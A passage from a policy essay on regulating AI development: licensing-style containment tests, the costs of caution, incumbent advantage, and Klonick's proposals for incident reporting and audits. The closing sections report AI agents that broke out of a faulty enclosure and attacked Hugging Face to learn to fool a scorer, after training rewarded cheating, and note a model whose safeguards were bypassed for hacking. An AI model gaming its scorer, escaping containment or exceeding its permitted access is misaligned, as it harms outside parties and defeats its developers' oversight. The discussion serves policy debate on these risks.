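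A rule like the one in the Dangerous Wild Animals Act could avoid this problem. Under the Act, breaking a licence condition is a crime, but keepers have a defence if they can prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. If the law made containment tests a condition of running the most capable models, prosecutors would only have to show that a developer had skipped one, so developers would gain nothing from ignorance. This seems fairer than convicting a company for failing to foresee harm, because the company would know in advance exactly what it had to do.

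### The cost of caution

Each of these rules would sometimes delay a useful system. The government forced Fable 5 offline because of reports that people could get around the model's safeguards and use it for hacking. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders replied that other models could already do the same things, and that defenders did them routinely. If they were right, the shutdown took a tool away from defenders and did little to hinder attackers.

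Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on release could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. That is a reason to be careful about which models the rules cover, but a weak argument against checking a test environment before running an agent in it. Uncertainty also burdens companies. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes an industry that has to guess what the government will do next, and published rules would reduce that guesswork.

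Large companies can bear these costs more easily than small ones. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out when the White House previewed its framework. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that big companies might use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. Legislators could reduce this problem by applying the strictest rules only to the most capable models, though a small company that runs such a model can do as much damage as a large one.

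### Does talk of rogue machines lead to the wrong rules?

Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, thinks that discussing what the machines wanted can mislead legislators. In its account of the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI described models so capable and determined that they fought their way out. Klonick argues that this description also advertises the models and makes a kill switch look like the obvious remedy. But OpenAI had lowered its own safeguards and built a faulty enclosure. A remedy is also hard to replace once legislators have chosen it. For example, people still have to click through cookie notices.

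Klonick would instead require companies to report incidents, let independent auditors examine how they contain and test their models, meet security standards for internal tests, and pay for harm to outsiders. These rules make sense whatever one thinks an AI system is. A zoo should report an escaped tiger, a bank should report an employee who steals from customers, and a car maker should report failing brakes. Klonick notes that most existing and proposed AI rules do not apply to companies' internal use of models, where the break-ins of 2026 began.

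Klonick is right that developers' choices should come first, but what an agent was trying to do can show which choices were bad. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool a scorer, and OpenAI later found that a training run had rewarded elaborate cheating. An inspector who examined only the system containing the agents would have missed this training problem. Stronger containment also wouldn't protect a customer who later ran the same model somewhere else.
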